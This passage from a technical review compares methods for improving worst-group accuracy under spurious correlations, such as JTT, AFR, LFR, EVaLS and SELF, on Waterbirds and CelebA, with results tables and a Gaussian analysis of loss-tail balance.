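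If balance is what matters, replacing the images in the error set with others from the same groups should make little difference. Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the Waterbirds error set with a random image from its group, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 86.0%. The misclassified images were therefore hardly more useful than others from the same groups.

Worst-group accuracy fell much further in a coarser swap, in which Liu and colleagues replaced the majority images in the error set with random majority images, regardless of class. About three-quarters of all majority images show landbirds on land, so a random draw of 140 would contain about 108 of them, compared with 4 in the original error set. Landbirds would then dominate the new training set, which may explain the drop. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) likewise finds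 that retraining the last layer helps significantly only when the retraining data is better balanced across groups than the original training data.

### Fixed and recomputed selections

JTT and CVaR both emphasize high-loss examples, but JTT selects them once and CVaR reselects them at every step. To isolate this difference, Liu and colleagues modified JTT on Waterbirds to replace the error set with the final model's own errors every K epochs. They retuned the other settings for each K.

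| Epochs between updates (K) | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never (standard JTT) | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |

Frequent updates lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 15 points, while occasional updates did not lower it. At K = 10, worst-group accuracy was close to CVaR's 75.9%.

Liu and colleagues also tracked which examples CVaR emphasized. On Waterbirds the best setting was α = 0.2, which selects 959 images, four times as many as in the two minority groups combined. At some points in training this set included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land, compared with nearly 90% for JTT's error set. Liu and colleagues report that waterbirds on land made up a fluctuating 1% to 10% of the CVaR set, but the upper figure can't be right for a set of this size, since all 56 of them would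 make up only 5.8%.

On CelebA, the best α was 0.00852, exactly the share of blond men in the training data. At that α, blond men made up a slightly larger share of the CVaR set than of JTT's error set, but the CVaR set contained only 13% of the blond men, compared with nearly 95% for JTT's. On MultiNLI, with α = 0.5, the worst group's share of the CVaR set fell steadily during training.

Liu and colleagues leave open why a fixed set works better, but the two-input model suggests an explanation. Upweighting minority examples reduces s, the model's reliance on the spurious attribute, which shrinks the difference in loss between the groups. If s falls below zero, majority examples have the higher losses, and a recomputed selection upweights them, which raises s again. A model therefore gets worse at identifying minority examples as it loses its bias, a problem that a separate biased model doesn't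 have. Learning from Failure also recomputes its weights at every step, but its biased network never trains on the reweighted data.

Outliers are another possible cause of the instability. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, measured how much the worst-group test accuracy of models trained on CelebA varied from epoch to epoch. The standard deviation was 21.5 points for CVaR and 8.6 for ERM. When CVaR ignored the 1% of examples with the highest losses in each batch, its standard deviation fell to 16.8. That is still about twice ERM's, so outliers of this kind explain only part of the variation.

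### Weighting by disagreement probability

JTT treats a narrow mistake and a confident one alike. With two classes, an example whose correct label has a probability of 0.49 gets the full weight λ, as does one with a probability of 0.01, while an example at 0.51 gets a weight of 1. Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, replaced this cutoff with a continuous weight. They start from the aim of minimizing the larger of two losses, the average over all majority examples and the average over all minority examples. As long as the minority loss is larger, this means minimizing a weighted loss in which each example counts in proportion to its probability of belonging to the minority. Without group labels, Han and colleagues estimate that probability by the chance that a biased model disagrees with the label. An example's probability of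 selection for training is then

r(x, y) = (1 − p_B(y | x)) / Σⱼ (1 − p_B(yⱼ | xⱼ))

where p_B is the probability that the biased model gives to the correct label, and the sum runs over all training examples.

The method differs from JTT in other ways. The biased model trains with generalized cross-entropy, as in Learning from Failure. The final model starts from the biased model's parameters because the derivation requires a higher loss on the minority group, and a freshly initialized network has about the same loss on both groups. On most of the image datasets, random cropping, color changes and rotation add variety to the few minority images.

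The table compares worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments, and accuracy on minority examples on BFFHQ, where the task is to tell young faces from old and gender is the spurious attribute. Gradient-norm sampling, an earlier method from *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022), selects examples in proportion to the size of their gradient under a biased model.

| Method | BFFHQ | CelebA | CivilComments |
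|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.9% | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 56.1% | 81.5% | 69.3% |
| Gradient-norm sampling | 70.1% | 88.8% | 70.6% |
| Disagreement probability | 76.8% | 88.9% | 70.9% |

Disagreement weighting improves greatly on JTT on the two image datasets, but its differences from gradient-norm sampling on CelebA and CivilComments are smaller than the variation between runs. This is expected because the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a two-class model's outputs is itself proportional to 1 − p, so the two methods weight examples similarly. On CivilComments, disagreement weighting also had lower average accuracy than JTT (82.9% versus 91.1%).

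The continuous weights alone explain little of the gain. Without the other changes, accuracy on the BFFHQ minority was 54.6%, slightly below ERM. Starting from the biased model's parameters raised it to 57.5%, generalized cross-entropy to 63.4%, and the image changes to 76.8%. Han and colleagues applied the same image changes to the competing methods, so the changes don't give their method an unfair advantage over JTT.

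The formula can also overcorrect. Suppose the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on majority examples and 0.05 on minority examples, so their weights are 0.01 and 0.95. If the minority makes up 0.5% of the original data, as in BFFHQ, it makes up about 32% of the resampled data. If it makes up 5% of the original data, it makes up 83% of the resampled data, and with two classes the spurious attribute then points to the wrong label most of the time. A biased model that separates the two groups better makes this worse, because with perfect separation the resampling would select only minority examples.

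Han and colleagues can counteract this with a temperature τ, which divides the biased model's outputs before they are converted to probabilities. A higher temperature makes the model less confident and so gives majority examples more weight. In the 5% example, with two classes, τ = 1.3 reduces the minority share from 83% to about 63%. Their results on Colored MNIST fit this account. The best temperature was 1.0 with a 0.5% minority and 1.1 with a 5% minority, although in the second case accuracy differed by only 0.2 points between the two values. Continuous weights remove the need to choose λ, but the temperature partly replaces it in setting the balance of the training data.

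## Building a reweighting set from held-out losses

Just Train Twice has to stop training its first model before it memorizes the minority examples, then train a full second network. Four later methods avoid both steps. They run a fully trained ERM model on held-out examples, use its outputs to weight or select those examples, and retrain only the last layer on the weighted or selected set. None needs group labels to build this set, but most need them to choose settings.

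### Why the data is held out and the features frozen

Even after a network has memorized its training examples, it still does badly on new minority examples. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, point out that this weakness is why spurious correlations are a problem, and they use it to find minority examples in held-out data. Any fully trained model will do, so there is no need to choose when to stop training. However, the held-out examples can't be used to train the features.

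Retraining only the last layer can work because ERM features contain enough information about the birds, as Kirichenko and colleagues had already shown. It also needs fewer reweighting examples because the last layer is small. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, so a two-class last layer has about 4,000 parameters, compared with more than 23 million in the rest of the network. Retraining is also fast, since the features of each image can be computed once and stored, after which a new last layer takes less than a minute to fit. Qiu and colleagues found that their method took 6% longer than ERM on average, while Just Train Twice took 205% longer.

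LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested whether retraining the last layer requires data the model has not already trained on. They balanced the classes, but not the groups, and retrained the last layer on either the original training examples or a held-out part of the training set. With the original examples, worst-group accuracy was 71.0% on Waterbirds and 66.9% on CelebA, about the same as before retraining (72.6% and 66.3%). With held-out examples, it rose to 77.4% and 73.0%, although these are the best results from four ways of splitting the data. The original examples probably didn't help because the model had memorized the minority examples among them, which therefore had almost no loss and hardly affected the new last layer.

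### Automatic feature reweighting

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), the method of Qiu and colleagues, starts from a training set with class labels:

1. Split the training set at random, with 80% for the first model and 20% for the reweighting set.
2. Train a model by ERM on the larger part until it converges.
3. For each example i in the reweighting set, record p_i, the probability that the model gives to the correct class, and compute a weight.
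4. Freeze the features and continue training the last layer on the weighted loss.

The weight is

μᵢ = β_y·exp(−γ·pᵢ) / Σⱼ β_yⱼ·exp(−γ·pⱼ)

where β_y is one divided by the number of examples of class y in the reweighting set. The weights don't change during retraining. A penalty, λ times the squared distance between the new last layer and the old one, keeps the model from sacrificing the majority groups. The output is the original network with a new last layer. Its settings are γ, λ and the number of retraining steps, which Qiu and colleagues choose by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

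With γ = 0, the method only balances the classes. With γ = 4.4, an example with p = 0.1 gets 34 times the weight of one in the same class with p = 0.9, because the exponential is 0.644 for the first and 0.019 for the second. With γ = 2, it gets five times the weight. The exact formula matters little, since two other decreasing functions of p gave worst-group accuracies of 89.3% and 89.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 90.4% for the exponential.

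The table shows what the weights do to Waterbirds at γ = 4.4. The image counts are a fifth of the training set's.

| Group | Images in reweighting set | Share of images | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (majority) | about 700 | 73% | 23% |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | about 37 | 4% | 15% |
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | about 11 | 1% | 31% |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | about 211 | 22% | 31% |

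Images with water backgrounds now have 50% of the waterbirds' weight and 39% of the landbirds', instead of 95% and 5%, so the background predicts the label poorly. But nearly a third of the total weight is on about eleven images.

On CelebA, no value of γ comes close to balancing the groups. Blond women outnumber blond men 16 to 1 and have fairly high losses. With γ = 0, blond men get too little weight for the last layer to learn much from them. With γ = 4, accuracy rises for both blond groups but falls for both of the others. To check whether a better formula would help, Qiu and colleagues trained a small neural network to turn the model's predictions and the class label into balanced weights. It failed too, because blond people with the same p must get the same weight, whatever their gender. Blond men can make up half of the class's weight only if there are values of p at which at least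 half of the blond people are men. With weights based on the true groups, the same last layer reached a worst-group accuracy of about 86%, four points more than AFR.

The best γ also differs between datasets. Qiu and colleagues ran AFR for a fixed 100 steps with no penalty, and got these worst-group accuracies:

| γ | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.3% | 75.9% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 81.1% |
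| 4 | 84.4% | 72.1% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 61.0% |
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% |

Almost any value of γ improves on ERM, but the wrong one loses up to 20 points on CelebA. Elsewhere, Qiu and colleagues say CelebA performance is almost constant across a wide range of γ. They usually keep the retraining step with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels, so some of that stability probably comes from the labels.

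### Loss-based feature reweighting

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, argue that AFR works poorly when the minority is very small, because many lightly weighted majority examples still add up to a large total. Their method, loss-based feature reweighting (LFR), selects equal numbers instead:

1. Train a model by ERM on 80% of the data, with balanced classes, and run it on the other 20%.
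2. Within each class, separate the examples that the model classifies correctly from those that it misclassifies.
3. Take the s misclassified examples with the highest losses and the s correct examples with the lowest.
4. Fit a new last layer to the 4s examples from the two classes.

One sentence in the paper's method section gives the opposite rule for step 3, but the abstract, the figure captions and the reasoning support this version. The only setting specific to the method is s, which Ghaznavi and colleagues tune with group labels. They usually set it near the number of errors in the class with fewer errors. At that value, the method takes every error in that class, so the loss ranking affects only which correct examples it takes from that class and which examples it takes from the other.

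They tested LFR on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of images that follow the background pattern. The table gives worst-group accuracies, including for variants that replace one or both loss rankings with random selection.

| Method | 70% follow pattern | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.4% | 83.4% | 76.4% | 71.3% |
| LFR | 79.7% | 83.8% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| Random choice of errors only | 84.7% | 84.3% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
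| Random choice of correct examples only | 81.1% | 83.4% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| Random choice of both | 75.5% | 78.6% | 75.1% | 67.5% |
| Deep feature reweighting (group labels) | 91.6% | 87.3% | 88.4% | 88.8% |

At 95%, choosing examples by the two loss rankings adds 19 points over choosing them at random, and either ranking alone gives most of that gain. At 70%, LFR does worse than the model it started from. Ghaznavi and colleagues explain that when the correlation is weak, many errors have causes other than the background, so a high loss no longer indicates a minority example. AFR does better than LFR at 70% (86.7%) but much worse at 90% (76.4%). The 76.4% is also far below the 90.4% that Qiu and colleagues report for AFR on the standard dataset, so this comparison may understate AFR's performance.

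### EVaLS and the two loss tails

LFR needs errors to work with, so it would select nothing if the model classified every held-out example correctly. EVaLS (Environment-based Validation and Loss-based Sampling), which Ghaznavi and colleagues introduced in 2024, ignores whether a prediction is correct. It needs a trained ERM model and a held-out set with class labels, for which they use the validation set:

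1. Divide the held-out set at random into two halves.
2. In one half, rank the examples of each class by their loss under the ERM model.
3. Take the k examples with the highest losses and the k with the lowest from each class.
4. Fit the last layer to these 2k examples per class, with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights.
5. Repeat with other values of k and of the penalty, and keep the last layer with the best worst-case accuracy across environments in the other half.

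EVaLS infers the environments from the model's outputs, so it uses no group labels at any stage. The EVaLS-GL variant uses true groups in step 5. The values of k ranged from 20 to 60 on Waterbirds and from 50 to 300 on CelebA.

A small invented class shows how AFR and EVaLS change group shares. Suppose a held-out set contains 20 waterbirds, 16 on water and 4 on land. The model gives the correct class these probabilities:

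| Background | Probability of correct class |
|---|---|
| Water (16 images) | 0.9 for 14 images, 0.5 for one, 0.2 for one |
| Land (4 images) | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 |

For AFR at γ = 4.4, the exponentials add up to 0.79 for the images on water and 1.63 for those on land. β_y is the same for the whole class and cancels out, so the images on land have 67% of the weight. With k = 4, EVaLS selects the four birds with the highest losses (three on land and the one on water with p = 0.2) and the four with the lowest losses, which are all on water. Three of the eight selected birds, or 38%, are therefore on land.

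The next table adds other settings. For AFR, the last column gives the effective sample size, 1/Σμᵢ², where the weights μᵢ sum to 1 within the class. This is the number of equally weighted images that would give an average of the same precision.

| Method and setting | Share on land | Effective number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Original class | 20% | 20 |
| AFR, γ = 2 | 43% | 12.6 |
| AFR, γ = 4.4 | 67% | 5.3 |
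| EVaLS, k = 2 | 50% | 4 |
| EVaLS, k = 4 | 38% | 8 |
| EVaLS, k = 6 | 33% | 12 |

Both methods increase the minority's share by giving up data. AFR can overshoot, as it does here at γ = 4.4, because it doesn't limit the share that goes to high-loss images. EVaLS can't raise the minority's share far above one half as long as its low-loss tail contains only majority examples, but a large k dilutes the minority. On CelebA, half of the validation set contains only about 91 blond men, so with k = 300 they could make up at most 15% of the 600 selected blond people, even if the ranking were perfect.

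EVaLS reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.4% on Waterbirds and 85.3% on CelebA. The Waterbirds result is weak evidence for group inference, because each class in its validation set already has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds. When LaBonte and colleagues retrained a last layer on half of this set without selection, they got 88.0%, and balancing the classes raised this to 92.6%. CelebA is a better test, since its validation set is about as unbalanced as its training set. The same two baselines reached only 41.9% and 73.7% on CelebA.

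Ghaznavi and colleagues tested whether the loss tails matter by replacing them with the misclassified examples of each class and an equal number of correctly classified ones chosen at random.

| Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Loss tails (EVaLS) | 88.4% ± 3.1 | 85.3% ± 0.4 |
| Misclassified and random correct examples | 77.8% ± 5.2 | 85.9% ± 1.0 |

The results may differ because the Waterbirds validation set is balanced. If the model's accuracy on each of the four groups there matches the ERM test accuracy given earlier, almost all the misclassified birds are minority examples, and so are about 40% of the correctly classified ones. About 70% of the selected landbirds and 35% of the selected waterbirds would then have a water background, so the background would be correlated with the wrong class. The selection would also contain only about 40 waterbirds. In CelebA, a random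 sample of correctly classified blond people is nearly all majority examples anyway, so choosing them from the low-loss tail adds little. The ablation therefore doesn't show that loss tails are better in general.

### SELF and disagreement between models

Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), the method of LaBonte and colleagues, can do without losses altogether. Its main version compares the finished ERM model with a copy saved early in training:

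1. Run both models on a held-out set, which needs no labels at this point.
2. Measure how far their predicted probabilities differ on each example, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. Select the n examples with the largest differences and obtain their class labels.
4. Continue training the ERM model's last layer on these examples, sampling the classes equally.

LaBonte and colleagues tried n = 20, 100 and 500, with copies of the model saved 10%, 20% and 50% of the way through training. They used group labels to choose among these settings and learning rates.

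The two-input model shows why disagreement can find minority examples. Suppose the early copy has c = 1 and s = 2, and the finished model has c = 2 and s = 1. A majority example has a margin of 3 under both, so the models agree. A minority example has a margin of −1 under the early copy and 1 under the finished model, so the probability of its correct class rises from 0.27 to 0.73. Swapping the two models leaves the gap the same size. LaBonte and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear last layer, assuming that both models have the same features and the same total weight on the core and spurious ones. The early copy therefore doesn't have to be the more biased of the two, but the models must differ in bias, because two equally biased models would agree on every example.

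Other versions of SELF select the examples with the highest losses under either model, or compare the finished model with a copy in which dropout randomly switches off inputs to the last layer. The table gives their worst-group accuracies and the share of blond men in the CelebA selection, which would be 25% if the four groups were evenly balanced.

| Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | Blond men in CelebA selection |
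|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.1% | 80.2% | about 1% |
| Highest loss, finished model | 92.6% | 83.0% | 25% |
| Highest loss, early copy | 92.2% | 80.4% | 7% |
| Disagreement with dropout copy | 92.3% | 85.7% | 13% |
| Disagreement with early copy | 93.0% | 83.9% | 2% |

The Waterbirds results again don't distinguish the methods, since the held-out set was already balanced within each class. On CelebA, the share of blond men in the selected set doesn't predict accuracy. Selecting by the finished model's loss raised that share to 25%, but accuracy was slightly lower than when selecting with the early copy, which gave a share of 2%. Even random selection reached 80.2% accuracy, so much of the gain must come from class balance, a short finetuning run and settings chosen with group labels.

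LaBonte and colleagues suggest that high loss selects the most difficult or noisy examples, while disagreement selects the most uncertain ones. After finetuning on the high-loss CelebA selection, the model still misclassified about three-quarters of it, compared with a fifth of the selection based on the early copy. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also uses a model's uncertainty to detect reliance on non-core features without group labels.

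### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

The results below date from 2022 to 2024. LFR's results are on its 95% versions of the two datasets, and the other results are on the standard versions.

| Method | Use of group labels | Reweighting data | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | None | 66–73% | 44–47% |
| Class-balanced last layer (2023) | None | Half of validation set | 92.6% | 73.7% |
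| EVaLS (2024) | None | Half of validation set | 88.4% | 85.3% |
| EVaLS-GL (2024) | Choosing settings | Half of validation set | 89.4% | 84.6% |
| SELF, early copy (2023) | Choosing settings | Half of validation set | 93.0% | 83.9% |
| AFR (2023) | Choosing settings | 20% of training set | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| LFR (2023) | Choosing settings | About 20% of the data | 86.9% | 79.4% |
| Deep feature reweighting (2022) | Retraining and choosing settings | Half of validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% |

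AFR's 90.4% is the most impressive Waterbirds result among the methods that don't retrain on group labels, because its reweighting set had only about eleven waterbirds on land. On CelebA, EVaLS has the highest accuracy of these methods, three points below deep feature reweighting, even though it uses no group labels.

More recent comparisons are scarce. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran several last-layer methods on CelebA in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* and obtained 87.5% for deep feature reweighting, 82.6% for SELF and 80.7% for AFR. The methods ranked in the same order in the original papers, but SELF and AFR differ here by less than their standard deviations of 2.3 and 2.1 points. A fourth method, which weights each example by its estimated influence on the model, reached 85.7%. Other papers reuse old numbers. For example, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation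 for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reuses AFR's results from 2023.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) retrains a last layer on every saved copy of the network before choosing which copy to freeze, because a copy with low worst-group accuracy may still have features that support a better last layer. It reports an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. ProME has more access to group labels than AFR or EVaLS, because it fits its last layer to validation data balanced by group label.

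### Costs

All four methods lower average accuracy on CelebA: AFR from 95.6% to 91.3%, SELF from 94.4% to 91.7%, EVaLS from 95.5% to 89.4%, and LFR from 93.3% to 81.1%. On Waterbirds, whether the average rises or falls depends on how it is computed. Qiu and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, and their average falls from 97.3% to 94.2%. EVaLS raises the unweighted average from 90.3% to 94.1% on the test set, where half of each class has the unusual background.

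The reweighting sets are small. EVaLS fits 2,048 features to at most 240 Waterbirds images, so it needs a penalty on the weights, and Ghaznavi and colleagues warn that it may perform poorly on small datasets. AFR keeps every held-out image, but a high γ gives most of them almost no influence.

Small sets also make the results less stable. Over three runs on Waterbirds, the standard deviation was 3.1 points for EVaLS and 0.3 for EVaLS-GL, which differs only in using group labels to choose its settings. On CelebA, it was 6.1 points when SELF selected examples by the finished model's loss and 0.9 when it selected them by disagreement with the early copy. The choice of settings can matter even more. Worst-group accuracy on validation data differed by about 10 points on Waterbirds and 16 on CelebA between the best and worst combinations of k and penalty that Ghaznavi and colleagues tried.

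## When the two loss tails can form a balanced set

EVaLS takes equal numbers of examples from the high-loss and low-loss ends of each class, expecting minority examples at one end and majority examples at the other. Ghaznavi and colleagues support this with a proposition about when some pair of tails contains the two groups in equal numbers. If such tails exist in every class, and every class contributes the same number of examples, all groups end up the same size and the spurious attribute no longer predicts the label. But the proposition doesn't establish how large the tails are, and by the paper's measurements, the balanced tails on CelebA would contain only a few dozen people.

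### The condition for balance

Suppose the minority group makes up a share ε of the examples in a single class, with ε at most one half. The logit L is the model's raw output before it is converted to a probability. We assume that a higher logit means more confidence in the correct class, so the examples with the lowest logits have the highest losses.

Ghaznavi and colleagues assume that the features of each group follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features, and a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so each group's logits have a Gaussian distribution too:

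minority: L ~ N(μ_min, σ_min²), with share ε

majority: L ~ N(μ_maj, σ_maj²), with share 1 − ε

Here μ is a group's mean logit and σ is its standard deviation, or spread. The minority has the lower mean. A selection keeps the examples with logits below a cutoff α (the high-loss tail) and those above a cutoff β (the low-loss tail). If F(x) is the share of a group with logits below x, the selection contains equal numbers from both groups when

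ε·[F_min(α) + 1 − F_min(β)] = (1 − ε)·[F_maj(α) + 1 − F_maj(β)]

Putting the terms with α on one side and those with β on the other gives

ε·F_min(α) − (1 − ε)·F_maj(α) = (1 − ε)·[1 − F_maj(β)] − ε·[1 − F_min(β)]

The left side is the minority's surplus over the majority in the high-loss tail, and the right side is the majority's surplus in the low-loss tail. For example, if the high-loss tail contains 30 minority and 10 majority examples, the low-loss tail must contain 20 more majority than minority examples.

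The low-loss tail is easy to arrange. With β at the majority's mean, the majority's surplus is more than 1/2 − ε of the class, and it shrinks to zero as β rises, so some β matches any small surplus on the other side. The hard part is finding a high-loss tail with more minority than majority examples. Raising α slightly adds minority examples in proportion to ε·f_min(α) and majority examples in proportion to (1 − ε)·f_maj(α), where f is the density of each group's logits. The minority gains on the majority only where

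f_min(α) / f_maj(α) > (1 − ε) / ε

Balance is possible only if this condition holds somewhere. The ratio must exceed 4 when the minority share is 20%, and 19 when it is 5%.

### How the spreads decide whether balanced tails exist

The logarithm of the density ratio is

log(f_min / f_maj) = log(σ_maj / σ_min) + (L − μ_maj)² / (2σ_maj²) − (L − μ_min)² / (2σ_min²)

If the minority has the larger spread, the positive squared term eventually outgrows the negative one as L falls, and the ratio rises without limit, so suitable tails exist however small ε is. The same is true if the spreads are equal and the means differ.

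If the majority has the larger spread, the ratio has a maximum:

(σ_maj / σ_min) · exp[(μ_maj − μ_min)² / (2(σ_maj² − σ_min²))]

This maximum must be at least (1 − ε)/ε. Solving for ε gives the paper's condition:

ε ≥ sigmoid(−(μ_maj − μ_min)² / (2(σ_maj² − σ_min²)) − log(σ_maj / σ_min))

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Because the majority has the larger spread, it also outnumbers the minority at the extreme high-loss end. The minority has to make up that deficit over the range of logits where it is the denser group. The proposition therefore adds a tail condition, which requires the minority's surplus to be positive at the upper end of this range, where it peaks. The table shows the smallest minority share that each condition allows when the majority's spread is 1.5 and the minority's is 1.

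| Difference in means | Density condition alone | With tail condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 1.9% |

The tail condition has little effect here, but the difference in means has a large effect. Ghaznavi and colleagues conclude that loss-based sampling needs groups whose logits are well separated, and note that this separation grows as the model relies more on the spurious attribute.

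The proposition requires no minimum difference in means when the minority's spread is at least as large as the majority's, but the difference still determines how big the balanced tails can be. In the two-input model from earlier, the groups' average margins differ by 2s, where s is the model's reliance on the spurious attribute. Suppose both groups have a spread of 1 and the minority share is 5%. With s = 1, a high-loss tail containing about 5% of the class is half minority. With s = 0.25, the proposition still guarantees a balanced tail, but it would contain only about two of every billion examples in the class.

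The minority share also affects the difference in means. In Fazla and Hashemi's idealized network, the difference initially grows at a rate proportional to 1 − 2ε. A larger minority lowers the density ratio that balance requires, but it also makes the model rely less on the spurious attribute, so the groups separate more slowly.

### Measured means and spreads

Ghaznavi and colleagues measured the logits of trained models on Waterbirds and on the blond class of CelebA. The table gives each mean, followed by the spread in brackets. The signs are reversed for landbirds, where a more negative logit means more confidence in the correct class.

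| Class | Minority | Majority | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | −6.77 (6.31) | −19.17 (6.23) | 12.40 |
| Waterbirds | 2.55 (6.97) | 11.39 (4.75) | 8.84 |
| Blond people | −1.02 (7.64) | 6.42 (6.48) | 7.44 |

The minority has the larger spread in all three classes, so Ghaznavi and colleagues expect properly balanced tails to exist.

The Gaussian model seems reasonable near the middle of the distributions. If the classifier's prediction changes at a logit of zero, these means and spreads imply an accuracy of 64% for waterbirds on land and 45% for blond men. These are close to the ERM models' worst-group test accuracies in the same paper, which are 66.4% and 47.4%.

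The paper also gives the earth mover's distance between the two groups' logits, which is the average distance one group's logits would have to move to match the other's distribution. In every class, this distance equals the difference between the groups' means, up to rounding. In one dimension, the two are equal only if a larger share of the minority than of the majority lies beyond every loss cutoff, ignoring differences too small to affect the total. High-loss tails therefore contain a higher proportion of minority examples than the class as a whole, whether or not the logits are Gaussian. Even if that proportion is much higher, most examples in the tails can still come from the majority.

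### How small the balanced tails are on CelebA

In CelebA's validation set, LaBonte and colleagues count 2,874 blond women and 182 blond men, a minority share of 6%. EVaLS selects from half of them, or about 1,528 people, including about 91 men. The next table shows the expected share of men for several values of k, the number of examples taken from each tail, calculated from these counts and the measured means and spreads.

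| k | Share of class in each tail | Men in high-loss tail | Men in low-loss tail | Men in both tails together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.3% | 41% | 1% | 21% |
| 100 | 6.5% | 30% | 1% | 16% |
| 200 | 13.1% | 22% | 1% | 11% |
| 300 | 19.6% | 17% | 1% | 9% |

The table covers the range of k that Ghaznavi and colleagues tried, and none of these values produces a nearly balanced set. At k = 100, the selection raises the share of men from 6% to 16%, but 84% of the selected people are still women.

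Exact balance requires a high-loss tail that is at least half men. Under the same Gaussian model, that tail can contain at most 1.9% of the class, or about 29 people. At that size, it would include only about one in six of the blond men, and adding women from the low-loss tail would unbalance it. Men outnumber women by the most, about four, in a smaller tail of about 11 people. Adding four women from the low-loss end would balance the selection at about 15 people. A last layer with 2,048 features to fit could learn little from so few examples.

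These shares are calculated, but the measurements described earlier are consistent with them. The minority's share of the high-loss tail rose as Ghaznavi and colleagues tightened the cutoff, and blond men made up 25% of the CelebA examples that LaBonte and colleagues selected by the finished model's loss. Because that selection could also include people who weren't blond, men made up at least 25% of the blond people in it. That fits the upper rows of the table but doesn't test them closely.

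If the calculation is even roughly right, EVaLS reached its worst-group accuracy of 85.3% on CelebA with a selection far from balanced, so the proposition can't fully explain the result. A later workshop version, *Exploiting What Trained Models Learn for Making Them Robust to Spurious Correlations* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2025), describes the selection more cautiously. Its abstract refers to datasets with "mitigated group imbalance", while the 2024 abstract also called the dataset balanced.

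Waterbirds can't be used to test whether the two loss tails form a balanced set, because its validation set is already balanced within each class. If the held-out set instead had the training set's 5% minority share, the measured logit means and spreads imply that the highest-loss 5% of each class would be about half minority and would include about half of all minority examples. Balanced tails would be much more practical than on CelebA because the groups' logits overlap less. The means of the two landbird groups are about two spreads apart, compared with about one for blond men and blond women.

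### The effect of equal tails

The proposition allows the two tails to differ in size, but EVaLS makes them equal. Ghaznavi and colleagues chose this for simplicity, since it leaves only one number to tune. With equal tails, the minority's share of the selection is the average of its shares in the two tails. If the low-loss tail is 1% minority, the high-loss tail must be 99% minority for the selection to be balanced. On CelebA, the Gaussian model predicts a share that high only for tails that contain less than one in 10,000 members of the class.

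The landbird figures show how much using tails of different sizes could help. With a 5% minority share, the 1.8% of landbirds with the highest losses would be about 75% minority. Adding a low-loss tail half that size would balance the two groups exactly, while adding one of equal size would reduce the minority's share to 38%.

Taking different numbers of examples from the two tails would not fix the imbalance on CelebA. At k = 100, the high-loss tail is only 30% men, so every woman added from the low-loss tail moves the selection further from balance. If group balance were all that mattered, the high-loss tail alone would be the better choice.

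Experiments by Fazla and Hashemi show that this can work very well or very badly. They scored training examples by EL2N, which measures the distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the true label. With two classes, a single model's EL2N scores rank examples in the same order as its losses. They then trained new networks on 10% of the training data, selected in different ways. The table gives worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, a version of UrbanCars.

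| Selected 10% | Waterbirds | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.2% | 51.1% |
| Lowest scores | 39.9% | 35.6% |
| Highest scores | 88.1% | 28.5% |
| Balanced with group labels | 92.7% | 84.0% |

On Waterbirds, training on only the highest-scoring examples comes within five points of training on a selection balanced with group labels. That is plausible, since a 10% selection has about 480 images and the training set's 240 minority images could make up half of it. On UrbanCars-B, the highest-scoring examples do much worse than a random selection, even though 10% of the data is enough when the selection is balanced. The high-scoring selection may have contained so many minority examples that it reversed the correlation, in which case adding low-loss examples would have helped. Or it may have consisted largely of images that were hard to classify for other reasons. These experiments retrained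 the whole network, so the results might differ if only the last layer were retrained.

### Departures from the Gaussian model

The guarantee for a minority with the larger spread depends on the far tails of the distributions, where data are scarcest. At the other end of the CelebA ranking, the same formula makes the absurd prediction that blond men become denser than blond women again above a logit of about 63, nearly nine spreads above the women's mean. No real selection would reach that far, but the prediction shows that the guarantee comes from the assumed Gaussian shape, which a sample of 91 men can't confirm.

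Whether balanced tails exist can also depend on small differences between the spreads. If the CelebA groups kept their means but swapped spreads, the density condition would require a minority share of at least 13.5%. The actual share is 6%, so balanced tails would no longer exist. But at k = 100, the men's share of the high-loss tail would fall only from 30% to 21%. The expected minority share at a usable k is therefore a better guide to how well a selection will work than whether balanced tails exist.

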